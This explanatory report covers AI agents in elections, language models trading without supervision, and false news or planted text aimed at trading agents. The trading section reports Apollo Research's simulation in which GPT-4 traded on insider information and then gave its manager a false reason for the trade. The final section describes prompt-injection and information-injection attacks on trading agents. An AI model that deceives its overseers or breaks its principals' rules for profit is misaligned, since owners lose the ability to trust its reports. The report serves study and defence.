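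If a person had to approve every reply, the service could no longer answer within moments, as it is meant to. xAI could instead require a second person to approve changes to the instructions. This would have addressed the cause xAI gave for the May incident, after which it promised stricter review of such changes. The company could also show replies on sensitive subjects only to the user who asked. A false reply would still mislead that user, but it would not appear publicly under the name of a widely followed account.

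## Could language-model agents manipulate an election?

Language-model agents could plausibly tip a very close election, but nobody has shown that they have. In experiments, one conversation with a chatbot moves political opinions by several points, but most of the change fades within months. In real campaigns, unlike in experiments, only about one voter in a hundred gets into a conversation with a bot, which further limits the effect. Around the American midterm elections of November 2026, researchers documented many fake accounts and AI-made advertisements but found no evidence that these changed the result.

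### What an agent adds to a chatbot

Someone who wants to manipulate an election can give voters wrong practical information, change their preferences, or create a false impression of what other people think. If a county votes on 3 November, a chatbot that gives the date as 4 November misleads the person who asked. An agent with a list of voters and a texting account could send the wrong date only to one candidate's supporters.

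To change voters' preferences, an agent could identify undecided voters, contact them unprompted and hold thousands of conversations at once. Creating a false impression of public opinion depends even more on the ability to act, because one chatbot's answer doesn't look like the opinion of many people. An agent can create that impression by running many accounts, as in the campaigns described in the previous section.

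Campaigns have so far given software only part of this power. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (July 2026), the Republican strategist Eric Wilson says a person almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Convos, which sells such a system, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and by July had signed up roughly 50 for 2026.

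### Wrong answers about how to vote

Chatbots have become much more accurate about voting procedures. *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings*, from the States United Democracy Center, covers nearly 1,000 answers from ChatGPT and Google AI to questions about voting in six American states. Between autumn 2025 and the following winter, the share of answers with a verifiable factual error fell to zero for both, from 8.2% for ChatGPT and 6.9% for Google AI.

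Finding no errors in a sample doesn't show that a system never makes them. If the answers were divided evenly, each system gave about 250 in the winter round. A system that gets one answer in 100 wrong would still give 250 correct answers in a row about 8% of the time. Omissions were common. ChatGPT left out at least one candidate in nearly 90% of its answers about races for governor, and it mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of its answers.

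Better accuracy doesn't protect voters from someone who deliberately sends false messages. In 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them to skip the Democratic primary. This kind of attack doesn't have to change anyone's opinion, so a single message may be enough. It is also relatively easy to expose. For example, officials can publicly correct a false voting date if somebody reports it in time.

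Model refusals help only partly. Research by the Brennan Center for Justice at New York University, described in UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections*, found that the most popular chatbots generally refused to endorse conspiracy theories about elections but regularly produced text, images and videos that could sow doubt about the voting process.

### How far one conversation moves an opinion

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest persuasion experiment, which involved 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

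A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved opinions by an average of 10.5 points relative to the control group, while a 200-word message by the same model moved them by 6.9. Telling models to focus on facts and evidence raised their average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual, a concern in many warnings about AI and elections, added only 0.4 points.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear benefit from tailoring, but they found none from interaction either. The finding on interaction matters for agents because conversation is one of their main advantages over a leaflet. The two studies used different designs, and the *Science* result is precise enough that conversation probably does help, at least under the conditions of that study.

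Opinions about candidates may be harder to move than opinions about policies. In a *Nature* study by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, also from December 2025, more than 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, two months before the 2024 presidential election. The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site, reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. Similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles produced shifts of about 10 points. Nature Asia (2025) points out that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign could differ.

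These experiments leave open whether a skilled person would have done as well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The results for opinions on British policy were as follows:

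| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Further coaching, which included practice against the AI, did not improve their results significantly. The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words, sent after a minute and a half. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much it can write and how quickly. A texting campaign that keeps its messages to a sentence or two would lose much of that advantage.

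### Fading effects and the step from opinion to action

The effects fade at a fairly consistent rate across studies. In the *Science* experiment, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot that argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for lower, in-state college fees. Immediately afterwards, support was about 13 percentage points higher than in a group that watched an unrelated video. After five weeks, the difference was about 5 points.

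Hackenburg and colleagues waited longer in their 2026 study, measuring the effects again five to ten months after the conversations. By then the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign would therefore do best to hold its conversations in the last weeks before a vote, or to repeat them, though nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

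People may also change their opinion without acting on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 people and raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But they found no evidence that larger effects on attitudes went with larger effects on behaviour. A ten-point shift in opinion is therefore poor evidence of how many people will vote differently. The petition result may not carry over to voting either, because signing a petition takes much less effort than going to a polling station.

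Chen and colleagues found no difference in persuasion between a chatbot that identified itself as an AI and one that claimed to be human. Laws that require campaigns to disclose virtual assistants in the first message, such as those in California and North Dakota, may therefore do little to reduce persuasion, although they let voters decide whether to continue. Perceived partisanship may matter more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less effective at correcting economic misconceptions when people saw it as politically biased.

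### Persuasion at the expense of accuracy

The instructions and training that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the *Science* experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 factual claims and found that 81% were accurate. When they told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average condition.

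The falsehoods themselves don't seem to persuade people. Telling a model to make up information increased its false claims slightly but did not make it significantly more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both the *Science* and *Nature* studies, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." More likely, a model under pressure to produce many claims runs short of good ones. In the 2026 study, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

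People can't be relied on to notice false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05) to the participant's sense that the other side had lied or made things up. So a campaign that intends to argue honestly could still send false statements to thousands of voters, and their complaints might not reveal the problem.

One remedy is to restrict the material the agent can use. Tom Carroll, the head of Convos, told Wisconsin Public Radio that his system relies solely on data from the client. If the restriction works, it should reduce invented claims, but the client's material may still be one-sided or wrong.

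### From conversations to votes

A rough estimate of the votes gained multiplies four quantities:

votes gained = people reached × share who engage × shift × share who vote

The shift has to be the proportion of people who change sides. An average movement of 10 points on a 0-to-100 scale doesn't mean that 10% of people switched, because many may have become slightly more or less certain of the same choice. The 5-point figure from Chen and colleagues suits the calculation better because it measures the share of people who support a position, although the position was on a policy, not a candidate.

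Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts used a Convos assistant to text voters it had identified as undecided, in support of the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), the group counted more than 1.1 million recipients and over 10,000 replies, a reply rate of about 0.9%.

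If 5% of those who replied changed sides and 70% of them voted, an assumed turnout, the campaign gained

1,100,000 × 0.0091 × 0.05 × 0.70 ≈ 350 votes.

A voter who switches from the opponent changes the margin by two votes, and one who would have left the ballot blank changes it by one, so the margin would move by 350 to 700 votes. This could not have decided Taylor's race, which she won easily. Wisconsin's 2024 presidential election was closer, with a margin of about 29,400 votes, but reversing it would still have taken about 14,700 switches. Florida's official margin in the 2000 presidential election was only 537 votes, and the same campaign might have overturned it.

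Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each matters:

| Changed assumption | Votes gained |
|---|---|
| None | 350 |
| 90% of those who engage vote | 450 |
| The shift is 15.9%, the highest *Science* estimate read as a share of people | 1,110 |
| The shift is 0.7%, because real conditions weaken it | 50 |
| 10% of recipients engage | 3,850 |

The tightest limit is the share of recipients who engage. Even if the assistant had converted every person who replied, it would have gained only about 7,000 votes, less than half the number needed to reverse the 2024 result. With a 5% shift, reversing the result would have required about 38% of recipients to engage.

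Other evidence also points to a conversation rate of about 1%. Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw them, 73 had a conversation in which they made at least two statements. Vector Political, another texting company, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. The company estimated that 5% to 10% of people respond, but that includes people who reply once and stop.

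A 1% rate can still produce large numbers at national scale. Chen and colleagues estimated that showing their advertisement to 130 million American adults would yield 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. The estimate assumes that everyone persuaded votes and that the effect is as large as in a paid survey. They put the cost at $48 to $74 a vote, compared with $100 for video advertising, but the comparison favours the chatbot because they assumed that only 1% of the video effect measured in the survey would carry over to the real world. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. The median estimate was 14%, which would lower the cost of video to about $7 a vote.

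The low rate limits campaigns that have to approach voters, but it would not limit someone who altered the instructions of a chatbot people already use, as happened with Grok on other subjects in May 2025. ChatGPT has about a billion users, so a small bias in its answers about candidates could reach far more voters than any texting campaign.

### Fake accounts and apparent public opinion

Cyabra, a company that monitors social media, examined about 274,000 posts on six campaigns in five states between 31 August and 19 October 2026. UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections*, which relays reporting by the New York Times, reports that about one post in nine appeared to be inauthentic and that bots wrote a quarter of the replies to candidates' posts in the race for governor of Georgia.

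These accounts produced many posts but attracted few readers. Posts by real users received 99.8% of all views on X. If the one-in-nine proportion also held there, the average fake post got roughly a sixtieth as many views as a real one. A candidate or journalist who judges opinion by the number of replies could still get the wrong impression, even if few voters do.

Cyabra did not establish who ran the networks, and people operated some of the profiles, so the figures don't measure what autonomous agents did. The company's labels are also estimates. There is even less evidence on whether distorted impressions change votes. *Reckoning with AI Agents*, a report by Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert on a 2025 symposium at Oxford, lists distorted perceptions of public opinion among the risks that people discuss, but calls the evidence of actual effects "limited and mixed".

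### After the 2026 midterms

The midterms passed without the disruption many had feared. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that American intelligence agencies found attempts by Russia, Iran and others to influence voters, but that these appeared minimal overall and did not surge around election day. Nobody found signs of hacked voting systems or altered counts. The analysis firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew attention mostly from within their own circles.

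Domestic campaigns used AI much more openly. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted close to 300 AI-generated advertisements backed by more than $187 million, up from about $50,000 in 2024. One showed the Democrat James Talarico defacing a Bible. He won in Texas, but Democrats did well across the country, and the advertisement may still have lost him votes. These advertisements are also weak evidence about agents, because people commissioned and placed them.

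The low view counts and reply rates are reasonable evidence against a large effect through the channels that researchers examined, but much weaker evidence about private text messages, which leave no public record. Some foreign operations may also come to light later, as the political scientist Chong Ja Ian warned in CNA's article. Detection may also have been weaker than in earlier years. Three weeks before the vote, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported declining cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners.

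A small effect would be nearly impossible to find in the results, even if everyone had looked for it. In the Wisconsin example, the assistant changes the choice of about one text recipient in 2,200. Researchers could test for an effect that size by texting a random half of a group and comparing how the two halves voted, but they would need about 38 million voters, several times the state's population, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

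A campaign could learn far more by experimenting only on people who reply. The assistant would try to persuade a random half of them and give the others neutral information, and the campaign would later survey everyone about how they voted. Detecting a true shift of 5 percentage points would take about 3,100 completed surveys, less than a third of the number of people who replied in Wisconsin.

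## How well do language models trade when nobody checks their decisions?

Language models that trade without supervision usually lose money in public contests, and the most careful tests find no sign that they pick investments better than chance. The losses are weaker evidence of poor judgement than they appear, because most contests lasted only weeks and ran each model once. Larger records of deployed agents point to more specific faults, such as borrowing as heavily to buy volatile assets as to buy stable ones.

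### From market data to a position

In each cycle, a trading agent receives prices, its current holdings and sometimes news, reasons about them, and places an order with a broker or exchange. The order specifies an asset, an amount and sometimes a level of leverage. In the next cycle, the input includes the new position, which the agent has to keep, enlarge or close.

The cost of a bad order depends heavily on its size and leverage. Leverage means borrowing money to hold a larger position than the trader's own money would cover. An agent that has $10,000 and borrows $40,000 to buy $50,000 of bitcoin has a leverage of five.

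- The price rises 8%. The position gains $4,000, and the account is worth $14,000.
- The price then drops to 2% below what the agent paid. The position is now down $1,000, and the account is worth $9,000.

A 2% fall in the price has cost the agent 10% of its money. The drawdown, which is the largest fall from a peak to a later low, is ($14,000 − $9,000) / $14,000, or about 36%. If the price fell 20% below the purchase price, the agent would lose the whole $10,000. Exchanges usually close the position before that happens, which is called liquidation.

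The agent also pays to trade. If the exchange charges 0.05% of the position's value each way, a round trip of buying and selling costs about $50. Forty round trips would cost roughly $2,000, a fifth of the starting money, even if the price never moved.

### Alpha Arena and the Hong Kong currency trial

Alpha Arena is a series of trading contests run by the start-up Nof1. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, Nof1 describes giving six models $10,000 each to trade in real markets, with the same prompt and only numerical market data. The first season, in autumn 2025, covered cryptocurrencies and lasted just over two weeks. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* gives the final results:

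| Model | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +$2,232 |
| DeepSeek | +$489 |
| Claude Sonnet | −$3,081 |
| Grok | −$4,531 |
| Gemini | −$5,671 |
| ChatGPT | −$6,267 |

Together the six lost $16,829, or 28% of their money. Qwen and DeepSeek, the two that finished with a profit, had both doubled their money by 27 October, so Qwen's later drawdown was at least 39% and DeepSeek's at least 48%.

Fees explain part of the losses. Qwen paid $1,654, nearly 17% of its starting money, and Gemini paid $1,331 over 238 trades. Nof1 noted that agents in early runs took quick, tiny gains that fees erased. But Claude Sonnet made only 38 trades and still lost almost a third of its money, so overtrading can't explain all of the losses.

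Nof1 later moved to American technology stocks. A Bloomberg article reprinted by ThinkAdvisor reports that eight models competed in four contests, starting each one with $10,000 apiece. The conditions varied between contests and included high leverage and knowledge of rivals' performance. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of the capital in two weeks. Grok 4.20 had the best result, in the contest where it could see how its rivals were doing. It made 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt.

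The University of Hong Kong's trial had milder results. Ten models started with $100,000 each and traded currencies, precious metals and a stock index for six weeks from April 2026. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reports results from a 9.9% gain for Qwen to a 15.1% loss for DeepSeek. It ranks Qwen first in its main findings but elsewhere says Kimi K2.5 had the strongest return, so the winner is uncertain. GPT-5.4 took little risk and roughly broke even. DeepSeek, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each made more than 1,000 trades, and DeepSeek and Claude lost substantial amounts.

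### Gains in a rising market

Two academic trials appear more favourable. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports on Agent Market Arena, which combined four agent designs with five models. The agents made one decision a day on each of two stocks and two cryptocurrencies in August and September 2025. The paper concludes that they "consistently outperform" buying an asset and holding it.

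Its own results contradict this for Tesla. Holding the stock gained 46.9%, while the best agent gained 40.8%. That agent's return was slightly better than holding relative to how much its value fluctuated. For BioMarin, a drug company whose shares fell 6.9%, 16 of the 20 combinations did better than holding. An agent that often stays out of the market or bets on a fall will tend to trail a rising stock and beat a falling one, regardless of skill. One design also produced the same returns with all five models, so those five results count as one.

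*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) followed 21 models for 50 trading days between August and October 2025. All 21 made money on American stocks, with gains of 1.8% to 6.3%. On Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, 17 lost money, and the worst lost 57.6%. The results include no stock index for comparison, so the stock gains could reflect a rising market. General ability did not help much, since a model's score on a popular ranking of chatbots had almost no correlation with its stock returns.

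Yu and colleagues also tested whether the agents were guessing, by calculating what each would have earned if its decisions had taken effect several days late. On Polymarket, the delay reduced returns by about two percentage points. On stocks, a two-day delay raised returns very slightly. The agents evidently responded to current events, but responding quickly does not guarantee a profit.

### How much of a result is luck?

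A few weeks is far too short to measure trading skill. Suppose an agent truly beats the market by 5 percentage points a year, with its yearly result varying around that average by 15 points (one standard deviation). Its average lead would reach twice its standard error only after

(2 × 15 / 5)² = 36 years.

A poor trader that trailed by 5 points would be just as hard to identify. Large, repeated costs are detectable sooner, so the evidence of overtrading is stronger than the evidence that a model chose the wrong assets.

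In *Zero alpha* (2025), Magnus Ross compared the results of the first Alpha Arena season with those of a program that traded the same assets at random, with similar leverage and frequency. About 10% of the random runs did as well as the leading model had near its peak. Because the contest had six entrants, it is fairer to compare the leader with the best of six random traders. If the six were independent, at least one would do that well about 47% of the time (1 − 0.9⁶). Traders who hold the same few assets tend to rise and fall together, so the true figure is probably lower, but a temporary doubling by one or two entrants is still weak evidence of skill. The final losses also fell within the range of the random runs, so they don't show that the models did worse than chance.

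*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Jackson Wang, November 2026) provides the best evidence on how luck affects trading results. Wang ran six models a total of 91 times on replays of three periods in the American stock market: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rise of 2026. Two runs of the same model, identical except for the random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. If results follow a normal distribution with that spread, the best and worst of six equally good models, each run once, would typically end about 12 points apart. Leverage would widen the gap. Most contest rankings are therefore weak evidence of which model trades best.

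Wang separated selection from general market movements by fitting each run's returns to a standard formula:

*r* = α + *b*₁(market) + *b*₂(size) + *b*₃(growth) + *b*₄(momentum) + error

Here *r* is the daily return above the interest on cash. The four terms with *b* measure how much the portfolio moved with the whole market, small companies, growth companies and recent winners. Alpha (α) is the average return that remains, the part that comes from choosing particular stocks well. No run had a statistically significant alpha, and in the median run the four exposures accounted for 78% of the return.

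Because one year is a short sample, Wang also compared each decision with the same decision applied to a random stock from the same sector on the same day. The agents' choices ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where chance would give the 50th. Two models earned as much when Wang removed the news headlines, although all five models that traded regularly had favoured stocks with positive news. A simple rule that followed price trends made more money than any of the agents.

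Earlier tests on historical data often showed better results, partly because they let models use information from after the time of the trade. Many tests match news to prices by date alone, so a headline published at 16:05 can be treated as if it were available before the market closed at 16:00. With that error, a simple rule for trading on company results earned 0.32% per trade in 2026. With correct timing, it lost 0.07%. A model may also remember the test period. When GPT-5.6 Luna ranked stock movements from 2022 without being given any data, its rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual movements. The correlation fell to 0.25 for dates after its training ended.

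Asking a model to design a trading strategy instead of placing each order hasn't solved the problem. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) adjusted for the number of strategies each agent had tried, because someone who tries a hundred will find a few that worked by chance. Some of the strategies made money on new data, but none of their results could be distinguished from luck.

Newer models have not traded better so far. The six models Wang tested included Claude Haiku 5.5, whose training data ran to June 2026. But Wang describes the commercial models as mid-size, so the study does not show whether the strongest models would do better.

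### Are people any better?

Most professionally managed funds also trail the market, as the Bloomberg article points out, so failing to beat it doesn't show that models trade worse than people. A loss of a third in two weeks, however, is rare for ordinary funds. High leverage and a narrow choice of assets explain some of the difference, and Nof1 chose both for at least some of its contests.

The models had other disadvantages in the contests. They had little or none of the private research that a hedge fund buys, and in the first season they got no news at all. Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder, told Bloomberg that models need a sophisticated system around them "in order to even give them a chance". Nof1 sells a system for building trading agents, so he has an interest in that explanation, but it is reasonable. The article also cites a narrower test in which ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction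 of earnings estimates 68% of the time. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often a simple guess would have been right.

Successful agents may also be missing from the record. The investor Alexander Izydorczyk says no trading bot he tracks has shown a lasting edge, but he expects the owners of any that do succeed to keep quiet about it. Public contests could therefore look bad even if some private agents did well. Contests can also make models look better than they are if promoters advertise only the winners. Across 11 contests counted by the Flat Circle blog, at least one model made money each time, but the median model was profitable in only two.

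### Agents that traded for their users

A start-up's two trading services provide a much larger sample. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes both from inside the company that built them.

In the first, 3,505 accounts traded users' real cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026. Each agent ran the same Qwen model and could buy or sell 12 memecoins, highly speculative tokens that usually have no business behind them. Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit. The median account lost about half its value, but users together withdrew 92% of the currency they had deposited, which suggests that larger accounts did better. The service charged 2.3% on every trade, so a token had to rise almost 5% for an agent to break even on buying and selling it.

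The agents' trades were also correlated. On 1 March, within an hour, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token. An owner who checked one account would have seen an ordinary purchase and could not have noticed that many other accounts were making it too.

The second service, which began in June 2026, let users create agents for leveraged trading on an exchange called Hyperliquid. Most of them used pretend money at live prices. Barton and colleagues compared them with human traders on the same exchange:

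| Measure | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Trades that made money, over four days | 41% | 50% |
| Accounts in profit, over a week | 15% | 53% |
| Median return per trade | −0.094% | +0.002% |

This is rare direct evidence that agents do worse than people. The people came from a leaderboard, which may favour successful traders, and a few days in one market could have suited one group's habits. For example, about 78% of the agents' trades bet on rising prices, compared with about 60% of the people's. But the simulation left out some of the agents' real trading costs and closed their failing positions later than the exchange would have, so their real results might have been worse.

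A clearer fault is that the agents did not adjust their leverage to risk. A careful trader uses less leverage for an asset whose price swings widely, but the agents' median leverage was five in both calm and volatile markets. The median position lost 0.11% in the calmest sixth of positions and 0.98% in the most volatile sixth, while the share ending in liquidation rose from 0.7% to 4.3%. Liquidations made up only 3.2% of all positions but 74% of total losses, so an owner would have learned little about the danger from a typical day.

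Leverage depended mainly on the settings users chose, including a slider for risk. The developers tried to make the model more careful by having it state how far the price could fall before liquidation. Agents did this in 45% of the trades they opened, but their position sizes did not change. Positions opened with the statement were liquidated 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for those opened without it, probably because agents with aggressive plans were more likely to include the statement. Barton and colleagues conclude that a limit on risk has to be built into the software that handles the order.

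Many agents also held profitable positions until the profit was gone. About 43% of positions were up at least 3% at some point in their first day, but almost half of those closed at a loss.

### A shop that sold below cost

An agent's judgement is easier to assess when its bad decisions are immediately obvious. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent chose the stock, set prices, emailed suppliers and talked to customers.

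The shop lost money mostly because of the agent's own decisions. After an employee asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, the agent bought a batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost about $15. It also gave discounts to Anthropic staff, who were nearly all of its customers, and resumed them days after announcing it would stop.

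A second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer models and gave the agent better tools for tracking costs and customers. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to set procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before quoting to a customer. A second agent that acted as chief executive helped much less, probably because it ran on a similar model and had the same tendency to please. Both agents favored a contract to buy onions months ahead at a fixed price, until an employee pointed out that American law has banned onion futures since 1958.

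The improvement is encouraging, but both the models and the tools changed between phases, so it's impossible to tell how much each contributed. Running a shop is also less risky than trading with a leveraged account, because a badly priced cube can lose only what it cost.

### A profitable trade that broke the rules

An agent can also make money by doing something its owner would not have approved. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, showed this in a 2023 simulation that Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn describe in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*. GPT-4 managed a portfolio for an invented firm whose manager wanted better results and had made clear that insider trading was unacceptable. A colleague then told it about an unannounced merger.

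The model bought the shares in roughly three quarters of the runs. It then usually told the manager that it had based the purchase on market trends or public information. It did this less often when the researchers reduced the pressure or told it more firmly not to break the law, but it didn't stop altogether.

The researchers designed the scenario to tempt the model, and GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the rates are not a reliable guide to how current agents behave. Later work suggests that such behaviour depends heavily on the model. In *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), Biancotti and colleagues asked 12 models to play the head of a financial firm who could misuse customers' money to pay the firm's debts. The models' willingness to do so differed widely, and changed with the expected profit and the strength of regulation.

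In Apollo's simulation, a manager who read only the account balance and the agent's report would have seen a successful trade made for a reason that looked legitimate. To find the problem, the manager would have had to read the messages the agent received before it placed the order.

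## What can false news or planted text make a trading agent do?

In experiments, false news has made trading agents sell all their shares in a company or put most of their available money into one stock. False records of an agent's holdings did more damage, costing one simulated account 61% of its value in a month. Anyone can spread false news with a public post, but changing an agent's records requires access to the system that runs it. If many agents act on the same false report, their orders could also move the market price, but the evidence that this could cause a crash comes from a simulation whose results depend heavily on its assumptions.

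### False reports and planted commands

Suppose an agent trades shares in an airline. Every few minutes it receives the latest price, the account's holdings and recent news, and responds with a trade order. A stranger could plant a command in the news that tells the model to drop its strategy and sell. This is prompt injection, and the model has some chance of recognising it because news reports don't usually contain instructions for their readers.

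The stranger could instead post a false report that police have arrested the airline's chief executive. The report contains no command, but the agent's instructions tell it to take news into account, and selling would be sensible if the report were true. The agent therefore does its job as intended and still makes the trade the stranger wanted. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) calls this information injection.

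A filter that looks for planted commands won't catch a news report that is merely false. Filtering by wording helps little, since a true and a false report of an arrest can be identical. Somebody has to check the claim against another source, but that takes time, and a trader who acts on news profits from being early.

### Ten thousand decisions on fifteen stocks

Wang and Saxena tested a simple trading agent running on GPT-4o-mini. For each of 15 American stocks, they recorded what the agent did when given ordinary news, then added a fabricated item and ran the agent again. They counted an attack as successful if the agent changed its action (buy, sell or hold) or the number of shares.

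Fabricated information changed the decision in 62% of runs, compared with 14% for planted commands. Two false reports changed it every time, on all 15 stocks. One said a chief executive had been arrested, and the other said a finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflating revenue. The comparison slightly understates the effect of commands, because a quarter of them were instructions to misuse tools the agent didn't have. Without those, the rate for commands was 16%. An agent with many tools might be much more vulnerable to planted commands.

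As a control, the researchers reran the agent 150 times without any added item, and its decision never changed, so random variation doesn't explain the results. The control didn't test whether a harmless extra paragraph would also have changed some decisions, but a smaller test on one stock suggests that the content mattered. When the researchers removed either the named source or the signs of urgency from the report of the arrest, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%, although the claim was the same. The agent apparently responded to signs of credibility that anyone can add to a false report. It did check which company a report was about, since reports naming a different company changed only 7% of decisions.

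The full study covers about 10,000 decisions, but they provide less evidence than 10,000 independent decisions would. The main test used a single trading day and ran each attack ten times per stock, with settings that make the model respond almost identically each time. Wang and Saxena themselves treat the 15 stocks, not the individual runs, as independent observations.

Success also depended on what the agent was about to do. A false panel of technical indicators, statistics some traders use to predict prices, changed 91% of decisions when the agent had planned to hold and 12% when it had planned to buy. The researchers' explanation is that a fake signal can easily create a trade where the agent planned none, but can't outweigh real indicators that already favour buying. Part of the gap may come from how they measured success. The panel they describe points towards buying, so an agent that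 already planned to buy could follow it and still count as unaffected.

To estimate the financial effect, Wang and Saxena replayed two months of prices for six stocks. The account held $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. One false item of good news led the agent to commit about $16,000 of this $20,000. The account's balance alone would not reveal the attack, because the effect on it depended on the market. Repeated false good news left the account $1,309 better off on average than it would have been without the attack, mostly because one stock rose strongly. Repeated false bad news left it $309 worse off.

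### Stronger models and second opinions

Using a stronger model helped only partly. Five of the most effective attacks had a success rate of 65% against GPT-4o-mini, 44% against GPT-4o and 45% against GPT-5. GPT-5 ignored the report of the arrest for the two stocks in which it had no position, but often reversed its position in the three it had already bought.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 46% of its decisions when a false item appeared as an ordinary headline, but none when a label marked the same text as adversarial. A safety test that labels its attacks can therefore make a cautious model look immune. This comparison covered only three stocks and used 12 attacks chosen because they had worked well on GPT-4o-mini.

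None of these models was among the strongest by October 2026. Wang and Saxena argue that private investors would realistically use small, fast models, because news loses its value within minutes and an agent may make many decisions a day. That is plausible for rapid trading on news, but less so for an agent that adjusts a portfolio once a day.

Adding agents helped only in some arrangements. When three analyst agents reported to a fourth, which summarised their views for the trader, the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 9%. When the analysts debated instead, it stayed at 74%, because the discussion turned one false item into an apparent consensus. The researchers did not test whether the first arrangement would still act on true breaking news. If it ignored true news as well, an investor would gain little from an agent that reads the news.

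### False prices, memories and holdings

Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) also tested false news in *TradeTrap*, and they attacked parts of the system that a public post cannot reach. They compared an agent that chose its own tools and steps with one that followed fixed stages of analysis, decision and order. Each agent started with $5,000 and traded a technology-heavy set of about 100 Nasdaq stocks on replayed prices from one October, without fees.

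| What the attacker changed | Return, agent that chose its own steps | Return, agent with fixed stages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +7.8% | +0.9% to +1.0% |
| News, while prices stayed real | +5.3% | +5.8% |
| Instructions about strategy | +0.9% | +0.6% |
| Stored record of past trades | +1.9% | −0.2% |
| Current holdings shown to the agent | +9.8% | −61.0% |

The more flexible agent had earned 11.6% with genuine news, so false news cost it more than the table suggests. The agent with fixed stages did better with false news than in its clean runs, so its result shows no financial harm. Reversing the cues in the strategy instructions made the flexible agent place 391 trades instead of 47, and at one point it had nearly all its money in a single stock.

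False data about holdings had the most extreme effect. The flexible agent always saw holdings of zero for one stock, so it kept buying more. The price happened to rise, so this made a profit. The agent with fixed stages always saw shares still listed as its own, so it kept selling shares it didn't have. Selling borrowed shares, known as short selling, makes money if the price falls, but the potential losses have no upper limit if the price rises. The market rose, and the account fell to about $1,929.

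The simulated exchange kept a separate, correct record of the account's holdings throughout. If it had checked each order against that record and refused to sell more shares than the account owned, the attack would have failed even with the same model. This is complete mediation, an old security principle that the system carrying out requests should check every one.

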